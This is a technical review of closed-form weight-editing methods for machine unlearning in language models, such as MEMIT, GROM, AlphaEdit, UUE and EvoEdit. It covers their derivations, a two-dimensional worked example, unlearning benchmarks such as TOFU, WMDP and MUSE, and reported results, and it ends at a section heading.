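# Closed-form weight edits for unlearning that preserve retained hidden states

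## Unlearning, hidden states and the matrices built from them

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it loses what it learned from certain examples, called the *forget set*, and keeps everything else. The *retain set* contains examples on which the model should behave as before, and in practice is usually only a sample of them. Requests to unlearn can come from people who want their private data out of a model, from copyright holders, or from developers who do not want a model to help someone build a weapon. A closed-form edit is one way to meet such a request. An engineer runs the model over both sets, records some of its *hidden states* (the vectors a network holds for each token at each point inside it), stacks them into two matrices, and solves a linear system for a change to one weight matrix.

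Whether the edit worked depends on which model the edited model is compared with. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend the classical standard, the *retrained model*, which is trained from scratch on the training data without the forget set. Training involves random choices, so retraining gives a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if it gives the same distribution, and approximate if the two distributions are within a tolerance of each other, under some stated distance between weights or between behaviours.

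Under this standard, an unlearned model should match a model retrained without the forgotten data. Suppose a developer trained a model on mathematical reasoning traces without permission, and the traces made it better at mathematics in general. A retrained model would lack that improvement, so the unlearned model must lose it too, not just fail on the original questions. The unlearned model may still produce a forgotten fact if a retrained model could guess it or learn it from another document.

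Retraining is impractical for most developers of language models. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, point out that deletion requests arrive one after another, so if the law allows 30 days for each, two requests a month apart require two full retrainings. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) still calls retraining the gold standard, but computationally prohibitive for modern language models. Experimenters therefore often use a reference model that takes less compute to produce. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, fine-tune a pretrained model on invented facts and then ask for some of those facts to be unlearned, so their reference model needs only a second fine-tuning run on the retained facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does the same and labels the result "retraining". Image classifiers are small enough to retrain in full, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?*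 (2026) trains one from scratch for every split of the data.

The usual alternative to a closed-form edit is gradient-based unlearning, which trains the model in many small steps. These steps either raise the model's loss on the forget set (gradient ascent), often while lowering it on the retain set (gradient difference), or make the forget answers less likely than under the original model (negative preference optimization). Every step needs backpropagation through the network, and closed-form methods compete with gradient-based ones on running time as well as on how much other knowledge survives.

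### From a token to a key

A transformer language model keeps one running vector per token and passes it through a stack of blocks, each of which adds something to it. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, write block $l$ as

$$m^{(l)} = W\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)})\right), \qquad h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}.$$

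The token's vector enters the block as $h^{(l-1)}$. The attention part computes $a^{(l)}$ from the preceding tokens and adds it to this vector. The MLP (the feed-forward part) then rescales the sum, multiplies it by $W_{\text{up}}$, which expands it to several times its original width, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. The result is the *key*, $k$. The down-projection $W$ maps the key back to the original width, and the block adds the output $m = Wk$ to the residual stream. Llama models use an extra "gate" matrix to compute the key, but the key is still the input to $W$.

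Replacing $W$ with $W + \Delta W$ changes the output for a key $k$ from $Wk$ to $Wk + \Delta W k$. A closed-form edit is possible because this shift is linear in $\Delta W$ and, given the position of $W$, reaches the residual stream unaltered. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) observe in *GROM* that the same holds for the attention output matrix and for the final matrix that turns hidden states into word scores. It does not hold for $W_{\text{up}}$ or the gate matrix, because there is a nonlinearity between them and the stream. Researchers also prefer to edit the down-projection because feed-forward layers are thought to store facts.

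The control is exact only at the edited layer. Later blocks apply their own nonlinearities to the shifted vector, and the formula does not account for these transformations.

### The two matrices

To collect keys, Batorski and colleagues run the model once over the forget data and once over the retain data, without computing gradients. They take a key at every position whose next token the model should forget, in the forget data, or keep predicting, in the retain data. For question-answer pairs, these are the positions of the answer tokens; for plain text, they are all positions. The forget keys become the columns of $K_f$ and the retain keys the columns of $K_r$.

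One of their edits changes the down-projection of layer 8 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with hidden states of width 4,096 and keys of width 14,336. With $s$ forget tokens and $r$ retain tokens, the objects have these sizes:

| Object | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ and $\Delta W$ | 4,096 × 14,336 | the down-projection, and the change to it |
| $K_f$ | 14,336 × $s$ | one column per forget token |
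| $K_r$ | 14,336 × $r$ | one column per retain token |
| $D$ | 4,096 × $s$ | the shift in output that each forget token should get |
| $K_r K_r^\top$ | 14,336 × 14,336 | the retain Gram matrix: how strongly retained data use each direction |

So $\Delta W$ has about 59 million entries, under one percent of the model's 8 billion parameters. The retain Gram matrix is larger, at about 206 million entries, but its size does not grow with the number of retained tokens, so the formulas use it instead of $K_r$.

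An editor wants two things from $\Delta W$:

$$\Delta W K_r \approx 0, \qquad \Delta W K_f \approx D.$$

The first condition keeps the layer's output on retained tokens unchanged. The second moves its output on forget tokens by the *displacement target* $D$, for instance away from the word the model should no longer produce. Both are approximate because, with enough retained text, the keys normally span all 14,336 directions, some of them very faintly. Only the zero matrix then satisfies $\Delta W K_r = 0$ exactly. The two conditions also conflict when a forget key is a weighted sum of retain keys, since any edit that maps the retain keys to zero maps that forget key to zero too. The closed-form methods differ mainly in how they balance the two conditions.

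They also choose different vectors for the columns. Lin and colleagues use one key per fact, taken at the last token of the fact's subject and averaged over random text placed before it, and they build the retain-side matrix from 100,000 sampled entries of general knowledge. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, leave $W$ unchanged and insert a new square matrix, initialized to the identity, just after the MLP. Their keys are therefore MLP outputs, with 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3-8B instead of 14,336. The algebra is the same, but a direction along which retained data have little component in one space has no simple counterpart in the other.

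### What "preserved" can mean

In papers on these methods, "preserving retained knowledge" can mean that the edited layer gives the same output on the retained keys, that the whole model gives the same answers to retained questions, or that the model gets the same score on a benchmark. Only the first of these claims appears in the equations.

Preserving a layer's outputs does not guarantee that the model's answers stay the same, because the constraint covers only a sample of tokens and a user may type something outside it. Even for a question in the sample, when the keys come only from answer tokens, the constraint does not directly preserve the outputs on the question's tokens, which attention in later blocks uses as the model generates its answer. Batorski and colleagues also edit layers one after another and collect fresh keys after each edit, so every edit after the first preserves the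 outputs of an already edited model.

"Same answers" can mean the same generated text or the same probability for the correct answer. Maini and colleagues found that the text a model generates can get worse while the probability it gives to the correct answer stays the same. The correct answer can also lose probability but remain the most likely one, in which case the generated text does not change.

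A stable overall score is even weaker evidence, since gains in one area can offset losses in another. In one test by Batorski and colleagues, overall utility was 0.62 both before and after the edit, but the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on retained questions fell from 0.98 to 0.83. Slightly higher scores on questions about real authors and world facts offset this drop.

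### Where the methods come from

Closed-form unlearning in language models builds on earlier techniques. In 2022 ROME, and then MEMIT, rewrote individual facts in a language model by treating the down-projection as a lookup table from keys to outputs; MEMIT handled many facts in one least-squares formula. In 2023 a gradient-free method made image classifiers forget a whole class by removing directions that the hidden states of that class used. AlphaEdit, at ICLR 2025, confined fact edits to directions that preserved keys barely use. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit were designed to replace one answer with another. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted that a refusal is also an answer, so they set "I don't know" as the new fact and tested these and other editors as unlearning methods. Closed forms built for unlearning followed in 2026, including those of Lin and colleagues,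 Batorski and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues. *Nullify* (2026) solves for a similar operator but applies it to the hidden states as the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged.

### The tests

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that reported results depend on the choice of target, retained data and recovery test. Most of the evidence on closed-form edits comes from four kinds of test.

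**TOFU** consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Maini and colleagues fine-tune a model on all of them and then ask it to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which gives the tasks forget01, forget05 and forget10. For each forget question they compute a *truth ratio*,

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrase of the correct answer}},$$

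with every probability adjusted for answer length. A low ratio means that the model still favours the truth. They then compare the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference model fine-tuned on retained authors only, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. *Forget quality* is the p-value of that test. High is good, because it means that the test cannot tell the two models apart, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

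A p-value also depends on the number of questions, so forget qualities cannot be compared across tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, before any unlearning, the small model Phi-1.5B had a forget quality of 0.003 on forget01, which has 40 questions, and about $3 \times 10^{-13}$ on forget05, which has 200. Most of that difference is probably due to the larger sample.

*Model utility* measures how well the model performs on knowledge it should keep. It combines answer probability, truth ratio (rescaled so that higher is better) and ROUGE-L, each measured on retained authors, real authors and world facts. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference answer appears, in order, in the model's output. Utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single value near zero makes the whole score low.

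Some papers use TOFU without forget quality. Batorski and colleagues score forgetting by how low ROUGE-L, answer probability and *extraction strength* fall on the forget questions. Extraction strength is the share of an answer, counted back from its end, that the model predicts correctly when given the beginning. They average the three and then average the result with model utility to get a "Final Score". This score keeps rising even after the edited model's values on the forget questions drop below the retrained model's. Wang and colleagues report a ROUGE-L of about 0.40 on forget questions for a Llama-2-7B that was not trained on those authors, because answers share wording with their questions and with each other. An edited model with a ROUGE-L of 0.05 is therefore further from the retrained model than one with 0.35.

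**WMDP** is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The forget data are papers and documents from those fields, and successful unlearning lowers accuracy on the questions. Experimenters pair it with **MMLU**, a broad multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, where accuracy should not fall. Both tests offer four options per question, so chance accuracy is 25%. An edit that damages the whole model will bring both scores down to about that level, so a low WMDP score means little without the MMLU score. Where a paper reports one minus accuracy, as Batorski and colleagues do, chance is 0.75.

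**MUSE** uses long texts. For its News version, Lee and colleagues split BBC articles into forget, retain and held-out sets. In its Books version, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them, so the model must forget the novels but keep much of its knowledge of their content. *Verbatim memory* is the ROUGE-L overlap between the true continuation of a forget passage and the one the model generates from the passage's opening. *Knowledge memory* is the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's answers to questions about the text and the correct answers. It should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

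*Privacy leakage* asks whether an outsider could tell that the model once trained on the forget set. A membership-inference attack ranks forget passages against held-out ones by how likely the model finds their least likely tokens, and the AUC summarises how well the ranking separates the two groups. With $A$ for the AUC,

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{retrained}}},$$

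which papers usually give as a percentage. Zero matches the retrained model. A large negative value means that the forget passages still look like training data. A large positive value means that the model now finds them unnaturally unlikely, which also gives the deletion away. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that the attack is sensitive to the choice of passages and can vary a lot between random samples, so small differences in leakage deserve little weight.

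**Fact sets** such as ZsRE come from the fact-editing literature. In the version that Lin and colleagues released and Batorski and colleagues reused, each run removes 50 facts. *Efficacy* is the percentage of the original prompts on which the model still predicts the old answer, *generalization* is the same percentage on paraphrased prompts, and *specificity* is accuracy on neighbouring facts that the model should retain. The first two names are slightly misleading, because lower scores mean better unlearning.

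Of these measures, only TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's privacy leakage compare the edited model directly with a retrained one. Yoon and colleagues argue that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, which is a legitimate but different aim. The fact-set scores have no retrained reference either.

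## Preserving retained outputs as a weighted penalty

Since exact preservation usually rules out every edit, an editor can instead penalize errors and choose the edit with the smallest total penalty. One term penalizes changes to retained outputs, another penalizes missing the displacement target on forget keys, and a weight sets their relative importance. If the penalties are squared errors, the total is a quadratic function of $\Delta W$, and one linear solve finds its minimum.

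### MEMIT: general text in place of retained knowledge

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, rewrites thousands of facts at once. It might make a model complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". The facts to rewrite take the place of the forget set, so $K_f$ has one column per fact. $D$ is the gap between the output that would convey the new fact and the output the layer gives now. The edit minimises

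$$\|\Delta W K_r\|^2 + \|\Delta W K_f - D\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta W(K_rK_r^\top + K_fK_f^\top) = DK_f^\top$, and therefore

$$\Delta W = D K_f^\top\left(K_r K_r^\top + K_f K_f^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

Meng and colleagues derive this by assuming that pretraining left $W$ as the least-squares best map from all stored keys to their outputs. That is a strong assumption about a network trained by gradient descent, but the formula also follows if we define the correct output for a retained key as the layer's current output. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition when it restates the method.

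Nobody has the keys for everything a model learned in pretraining. The formula needs only their Gram matrix, though, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text:

$$K_rK_r^\top \approx \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top].$$

The expectation is an average over sampled keys, so $\lambda$ sets how many typical keys the penalty represents. Setting it to 15,000, the value used for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, is like preserving 15,000 typical keys, each weighted the same as one rewritten fact. Preservation therefore outweighs the edit 15,000 to 1 when the editor rewrites a single fact, but only 1.5 to 1 for 10,000 facts.

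No theory determines $\lambda$. When Meng and colleagues varied it, higher values gave more fluent text and better accuracy on neighbouring facts, but made the rewrites less successful. Their combined score peaked near 10,000. They used 20,000 for the larger GPT-NeoX, while *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 4,000 for a LLaMA model.

Tuning the penalty's weight does not prevent all damage to retained outputs. After 10,000 false facts were inserted into GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer on 98.9% of prompts about those facts. It preferred the correct answer on 73.7% of prompts about neighbouring subjects, down from 83.5% before the edit.

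MEMIT is also only partly a closed-form method. It finds the target output for each fact by running 25 steps of gradient descent on a vector added to the residual stream, so that the model produces the new answer. It then spreads the required change over six layers, solving the formula once for each layer. The 10,000 edits took 7.4 hours, including 6.5 hours to find the targets.

Li and colleagues tested MEMIT as an unlearning method by using it to replace answers with refusals, and it did badly in their main experiments. After they used it to make Llama-2-7B forget 40 real-world facts, the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.02 on the forgotten questions and 0.01 on the retained ones, so the model had stopped answering properly altogether. They attribute this failure to the length of the editing sequence. Because many questions can share one refusal, they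 reduced the number of edits by joining several questions into a single prompt and editing that. With this change, MEMIT did better than their gradient-based baselines.

A year after MEMIT, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) introduced an explicit preserve list for image generators in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. They edit the matrices through which a text prompt steers the image, using text embeddings, such as those of artists' names, as keys. To erase an artist's style, they make the artist's name produce the output for "art", and they add a squared penalty for changing the output for each name on the preserve list. If the list has fewer names than the embedding has dimensions, the matrix in the formula may have no inverse, so they also preserve every coordinate axis, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix. When they erased some of 1,000 artists and preserved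 the rest, image quality held for up to 100 erasures and collapsed at 500. When they erased only ten, they needed to preserve about 500 artists to keep other artists' styles nearly unchanged. *Empty SPACE* (2026) keeps the same two terms and adds a third to guarantee that the inverse exists. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) concludes that the closed-form editors in this family differ in how well they spare unrelated features. *AI Engram* (2026) tests the 2023 formula on language models using TOFU, where it did much worse than *AI Engram*'s own closed-form method, which trailed gradient-based methods overall.

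### GROM's objective and its solution

GROM, the method of Batorski and colleagues, applies the same idea to ordinary forget and retain text, with no need to break the text into facts. With $r$ retain keys and $s$ forget keys, it minimises

$$\frac{w_r}{r}\|\Delta W K_r\|^2 + \frac{w_f}{s}\|\Delta W K_f - D\|^2 + \mu\|\Delta W\|^2.$$

Unlike MEMIT's objective, this one averages each data term over tokens, so collecting more retain text does not by itself give the retain term more weight. It also adds a third term, the ridge, which penalizes the size of the edit. The engineer fixes $D$ before solving.

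The three terms have the derivatives

$$\frac{2w_r}{r}\Delta W K_rK_r^\top, \qquad \frac{2w_f}{s}(\Delta W K_f - D)K_f^\top, \qquad 2\mu\,\Delta W.$$

At the minimum they add up to zero. Moving the part without $\Delta W$ to the right-hand side and dividing by two leaves

$$\Delta W A = \frac{w_f}{s} D K_f^\top, \qquad A = \frac{w_r}{r}K_rK_r^\top + \frac{w_f}{s}K_fK_f^\top + \mu I,$$

and multiplying by the inverse of $A$ gives the edit:

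$$\Delta W = \frac{w_f}{s}\,D K_f^\top A^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists for any data. For a nonzero vector $v$,

$$v^\top A v = \frac{w_r}{r}\|K_r^\top v\|^2 + \frac{w_f}{s}\|K_f^\top v\|^2 + \mu\|v\|^2,$$

where the first two terms cannot be negative and the third is positive because $\mu$ is. So $A$ sends no nonzero vector to zero. The same inequality makes the objective curve upwards in every direction, which means that the solution is the only minimum.

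It helps to look at what the edit does to an arbitrary key $x$. Writing $k_j$ and $d_j$ for the $j$-th forget key and its target,

$$\Delta W x = \frac{w_f}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} d_j\,\left(k_j^\top A^{-1}x\right).$$

Every input gets a mixture of the forget targets, weighted by its similarity to each forget key. The similarity is an inner product weighted by $A^{-1}$, which divides each direction by how strongly it appears in the data. Two keys therefore count as close if they share a direction that is rare in retained text, and as nearly unrelated if they resemble each other only along common directions.

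### A two-dimensional example

Take keys with two coordinates and a layer with a single output, so that $\Delta W$ is a row of two numbers. There is one retained key, $(1, 0)$, and one forget key, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The target is $-1$, with $w_f = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} w_r + 0.46 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.74\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = -(0.6,\ 0.8)\,A^{-1}.$$

| $w_r$ | $\Delta W$ | Shift in forget output | Shift in retained output |
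|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.545, −0.727) | −0.909 | −0.545 |
| 1 | (−0.071, −1.035) | −0.871 | −0.071 |
| 10 | (−0.008, −1.076) | −0.866 | −0.008 |

With no retain weight, the edit points along the forget key and moves the retained output more than halfway to the target. Raising $w_r$ to 1 turns the edit towards the second coordinate, which the retained key does not use. This removes most of that shift and reduces forgetting by about 4%. Raising $w_r$ further to 10 has almost no additional effect on forgetting. The retained shift is $-0.06/(0.74\,w_r + 0.11)$, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/w_r$ but never reaches zero.

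The forget shift falls short because the ridge penalizes larger edits. With $\mu = 0$ and any positive $w_r$, the edit $(0, -1.25)$, which is larger than those in the table, would satisfy both conditions exactly.

The example is favourable because most of the forget key lies outside the retained direction. If the forget key had also been $(1, 0)$, both outputs would have changed by the same amount, $-0.476$ at $w_r = 1$ and $-0.090$ at $w_r = 10$. The weight would then determine which of the two conditions is given up.

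### The weights in a real model

Multiplying $w_r$, $w_f$ and $\mu$ by the same number does not change the result, because the factor cancels in the formula. Batorski and colleagues therefore fix $w_f = 1$ and set $\mu$ relative to the average diagonal entry of $A$. The remaining choices are the retain weight, the relative size of the ridge and the length of the target vectors.

They varied each in turn on TOFU's forget10 task, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives their results for the retain weight. The forgetting score is the half of their Final Score that measures forgetting. The unedited model has a utility of 0.601 and a forgetting score of 0.199.

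| $w_r$ | Model utility | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.988 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.979 |
| 25 | 0.295 | 0.965 |
| 50 | 0.508 | 0.943 |
| 100 | 0.585 | 0.906 |
| 200 | 0.605 | 0.841 |
| 400 | 0.597 | 0.756 |
| 1,600 | 0.598 | 0.367 |

A weight of 1, which was ample in two dimensions, also left the model with zero utility here. Some difference from the two-dimensional case was to be expected, because real forget and retain keys share many more directions and the edit changed five layers in turn. A weight of 1,600 preserves the model, but only because the edit then hardly changes it.

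Batorski and colleagues chose 100, which gives the best average of the two columns. A developer who wants to imitate a retrained model would instead choose a value somewhere between 200 and 400, where the edit matches their reference model's forgetting score of about 0.81 and keeps utility intact.

The right weight also depends heavily on the task. The tuned values are 10 for MUSE News, 80 for MUSE Books, and 1,000 for WMDP. MUSE Books needs a stronger penalty than MUSE News because its forget and retain texts are closely related. A developer with a new forget set has to search for the right weight. The search takes fairly little compute, because each trial requires a new solve and an evaluation instead of a training run, but it needs a reliable measure of both forgetting and utility.

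The ridge, which mainly keeps $A$ safely invertible, matters much less. Varying it from 0.001 to 0.1 times the average diagonal entry changed the combined score by 0.005, less than the spread between random seeds. The ridge visibly shrinks the edit only from about 0.3 times that average upwards.

Target length is a less selective control than the retain weight. Because $\Delta W$ is proportional to $D$, doubling every target doubles both the intended shift on forget tokens and the unintended shift on retained ones. Utility holds up at moderate lengths but not at large ones. Increasing the target length from zero to 45 raised the forgetting score to 0.866 and left utility at 0.600, but at a length of 200, utility fell to 0.127.

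The objective does give one general guarantee about retained outputs. Doing nothing costs $(w_f/s)\|D\|^2$, and the optimal edit cannot cost more than that, so

$$\frac{1}{r}\|\Delta W K_r\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{w_f}{w_r}\cdot\frac{1}{s}\|D\|^2.$$

With $w_r/w_f = 100$, the root-mean-square shift on retained tokens is at most a tenth of the root-mean-square target. This bound applies only to the average over tokens. A retained token whose key points in a rare direction adds little to the retain Gram matrix, so its output can move much further than the average without raising the objective by much.

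Fang and colleagues object to trading the two errors against each other at all. In their view, editors who want their edits to succeed give the retain term too little weight, and the damage builds up over successive edits. When they applied 2,000 edits in sequence with MEMIT, its score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5 to 51.6 on Llama-3-8B and from 83.1 to 63.6 on GPT-J. This is good evidence that small errors on retained outputs add up over a long sequence. It is weaker evidence against handling the whole forget set in a single edit, as GROM does at each layer.

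### How much one forget example contributes

Because the edit is an explicit function of the forget data, an engineer can compute exactly how it would change if one example were missing. Batorski and colleagues propose this as an audit for a provider who has to account for a person's deletion request.

Let $C_i$ hold the keys at the answer tokens of example $i$, let $D_i$ hold their targets, and write $\eta = w_f/s$. Removing the example takes $D_iC_i^\top$ out of the sum $DK_f^\top$ and turns $A$ into $A - \eta C_iC_i^\top$. The new matrix is still invertible because the ridge is still there. Inverting it from scratch for every example would be slow, since it has thousands of rows. The Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury identity gives the new inverse from the old one:

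$$(A - \eta C_iC_i^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} + \eta A^{-1}C_i M_i^{-1}C_i^\top A^{-1}, \qquad M_i = I - \eta C_i^\top A^{-1}C_i.$$

The only new matrix to invert is $M_i$, which has one row per answer token. Writing $\Delta W_{-i}$ for the edit without example $i$, the influence of the example simplifies to

$$\Delta W - \Delta W_{-i} = \eta\,(D_i - \Delta W_{-i}C_i)\,C_i^\top A^{-1}.$$

The bracket is the part of the example's target that an edit computed from the other examples does not produce. It equals $(D_i - \Delta W C_i)M_i^{-1}$, so the engineer can compute it from the full edit without solving for a new one.

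Removing an example therefore changes the edit little if other examples have a similar effect. If the forget set in the two-dimensional case contains the same key twice, each copy with half the weight, the edit at $w_r = 1$ is the same as before. Removing one copy changes it by only 11.5%, although removing both would cancel it. A small change after removing one person's record can mean that the record hardly mattered, or that the forget set contains a near-duplicate.

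The formula is exact if removing the example leaves the per-token weight $\eta$ and the other keys and targets unchanged. A fresh run of GROM would change $\eta$, because it would divide by the smaller number of tokens. In a multi-layer edit, the other keys and targets would also change slightly, because removing an example changes the edits to earlier layers and hence the keys that reach later ones.

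Batorski and colleagues computed the influence of all 400 forget examples in TOFU's forget10 task at layer 15, and checked the formula by solving for the edit again without the example. They measured each influence as its norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) divided by the norm of the whole edit. The largest was 0.042, and the values were tightly distributed, with no small group of examples dominating. The largest was 0.039 with the kind of target they use for WMDP, which pushes every forget token in one fixed random direction.

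These fractions need not sum to one, because norms do not add. If 400 examples made equally large contributions at right angles to each other, each fraction would be $1/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.05. As the forget set grew from 40 to 120 to 400 examples, the largest fraction fell from 0.173 to 0.079 to 0.042. These figures are much closer to one over the square root of the number of examples, which gives 0.158, 0.091 and 0.050. Batorski and colleagues read them as confirming a decline in proportion to $1/s$, but that would have reduced 0.173 to about 0.017 at 400 examples. Their $1/s$ bound applies to the absolute size of an influence, whereas the fractions also depend on the norm of the full edit, which can change with the forget set.

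An example's influence depends mostly on its vocabulary. GROM gives each answer token a weight between 0 and 1 according to how much more common it is in the forget text than in the retain text, and suppresses the distinctive tokens more strongly. The combined weight of an example's tokens had a rank correlation of 0.85 with its influence, compared with 0.52 for the number of tokens alone. The original model's performance on the answer, measured by ROUGE-L or by the answer's probability, had a correlation below 0.1.

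The audit measures how much an example contributed to the edit, not how much it contributed to the original training. An invented author who was never in the training data would still register an influence if the invented answers contained unusual words, while a passage the model had memorized perfectly would register very little if it used only common words. To find out how an example shaped the original weights, a provider would have to retrain without it or approximate that retraining with influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how the trained weights would have changed.

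## Confining the edit to directions retained data barely use

Raising the retain weight shrinks the shift in retained outputs but never brings it to zero. An alternative is to make preservation a constraint and choose the best edit among those that leave every retained output unchanged. If $\Delta W K_r = 0$, then $(W + c\,\Delta W)K_r = WK_r$ for any number $c$, so the edit can be as strong as forgetting requires without changing the layer's output on any retained key.

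The condition holds when every row of $\Delta W$ is perpendicular to every retained key. The vectors $v$ that satisfy $v^\top K_r = 0$ form the *left null space* of $K_r$. Finding them directly means decomposing a matrix with one column per retained key. Fang and colleagues, who built AlphaEdit on this constraint, use 100,000 keys, so they work with the retain Gram matrix, which is smaller and has the same left null space.

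The proof takes two steps. If $v^\top K_r = 0$, then $v^\top K_rK_r^\top = 0$ as well. Conversely, if $v^\top K_rK_r^\top = 0$, multiplying on the right by $v$ gives

$$0 = v^\top K_rK_r^\top v = \|K_r^\top v\|^2,$$

and only the zero vector has length zero, so $v^\top K_r = 0$.

The Gram matrix is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$. The eigenvalue of $u_i$ is

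$$\lambda_i = u_i^\top K_rK_r^\top u_i = \sum_{j=1}^{r} (u_i^\top k_j)^2,$$

which adds up, over the retained keys $k_j$, the squared component along $u_i$. It is zero only if no retained key has any component in that direction. Let $U_0$ hold the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, and set $N = U_0U_0^\top$. Multiplying a vector by $N$ keeps its part in the null space and deletes the rest, so $N$ is a projector: it is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Since $NK_r = 0$, any matrix of the form $MN$ meets the constraint, and every edit that meets the constraint satisfies $\Delta W = \Delta W N$.

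### The best edit within the null space

The remaining task is to hit the displacement target with an edit of this form. Wang and colleagues solve it for UUE (Untargeted Unlearning via Null-space-guided Editing), their method of November 2026. UUE edits an adapter, the square matrix they place after the MLP, so its $K_f$ and $K_r$ hold MLP outputs and $\Delta W$ is the change to the adapter. Their displacement target pushes each forget output away from a vector that favours the original answer, and the edit minimises

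$$\|\Delta W K_f - D\|^2 + \mu\|\Delta W\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta W = \Delta W N.$$

At the minimum, no permitted change to $\Delta W$ lowers the objective. Permitted changes have the form $MN$, so the derivative needs to vanish only after multiplication by $N$:

$$(\Delta W K_f - D)K_f^\top N + \mu\,\Delta W = 0.$$

Collecting the terms in $\Delta W$ gives the closed form

$$\Delta W = D K_f^\top N\left(K_fK_f^\top N + \mu I\right)^{-1}.$$

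The derivation used $\Delta W N = \Delta W$, and the result satisfies it. Multiplying the derivative condition on the right by $I - N$ removes every term that ends in $N$ and leaves $\mu\,\Delta W(I - N) = 0$.

An equivalent form is easier to interpret:

$$\Delta W = D\,(NK_f)^\top\left(NK_f(NK_f)^\top + \mu I\right)^{-1}.$$

This is ordinary ridge regression with each forget key replaced by its projection onto the null space, so the edit can use only that part of the key. If a forget key is a weighted sum of retained keys, its projection is zero. A direction that retained data leave unused helps only if the forget data use it.

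AlphaEdit, which came two years earlier, has the same solution with $\mu = 1$, and takes $K_f$ and $D$ from the facts to rewrite, as MEMIT does. Because requests arrive one after another, a later edit could undo an earlier one. Fang and colleagues therefore add the penalty $\|\Delta W K_p\|^2$, where $K_p$ holds the keys of all facts edited so far:

$$\Delta W = D K_f^\top N\left(K_pK_p^\top N + K_fK_f^\top N + I\right)^{-1}.$$

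MEMIT's formula for a sequence of edits uses the retain Gram matrix where this one uses the identity, and it omits $N$. The change takes one line of code.

In the AlphaEdit paper's test of 2,000 sequential edits on Llama-3-8B, the model preferred the new answer on 98.9% of prompts with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. The score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5 before editing to 67.9 with AlphaEdit and 51.6 with MEMIT. Projection improved both results, but AlphaEdit still lost about 22 points on neighbouring facts, despite being derived from a guarantee of no change. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys at one layer, and a prompt about a neighbouring subject has its own key.

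*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness of AlphaEdit in long sequences of edits. AlphaEdit computes $N$ once and protects earlier edits only with a penalty. Each edit acts through the part of its keys that lies in the null space, so the total size of those parts, $\|NK_p\|$, grows with every edit. The penalty grows with it, and later edits must increasingly compromise between learning the new fact and preserving the old ones.

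EvoEdit moves earlier edits into the constraint. After each edit it computes an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the columns of $NK_f$ and removes those directions from the projector:

$$N_{\text{new}} = N - QQ^\top.$$

Lyu and colleagues prove that, if $Q$ includes every such direction, the new projector maps a vector to zero exactly when it is a weighted sum of preserved keys and keys edited so far. In practice they leave out directions with small singular values for numerical stability, so the result is only approximate. They also consider rebuilding $N$ from an enlarged Gram matrix after every edit, as an earlier method does, but argue that rounding errors swamp the small eigenvalues the projector depends on.

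With the penalty gone, they use the Woodbury identity to rewrite the solution as

$$\Delta W = D\left(K_f^\top N K_f + I\right)^{-1}K_f^\top N,$$

where the matrix to invert has one row per edited fact instead of one per key dimension. They report speedups of up to 3.5 times over existing methods and test up to 10,000 edits. The approach does consume a finite resource. Every edit permanently closes the directions it used, so a provider that handles deletion requests this way has less room for each new one.

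Building the projector usually takes far more time than solving for the edit. In UUE's timings on Phi-1.5B, the closed-form solve took 5.5% of the total, and eigendecomposition and the computation of targets took the rest. UUE still ran faster overall than every gradient-based baseline. The arithmetic in an eigendecomposition grows with the cube of the width, so in Llama-3-8B, decomposing the Gram matrix of down-projection keys takes about 43 times as much as decomposing that of MLP outputs. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) calls scalability the main practical barrier to projection methods, because many of them need such a decomposition at every edited layer. When $N$ depends only on the retain data, as in AlphaEdit, the projector can be computed once and reused for any number of forget sets.

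### A threshold in place of an exact null space

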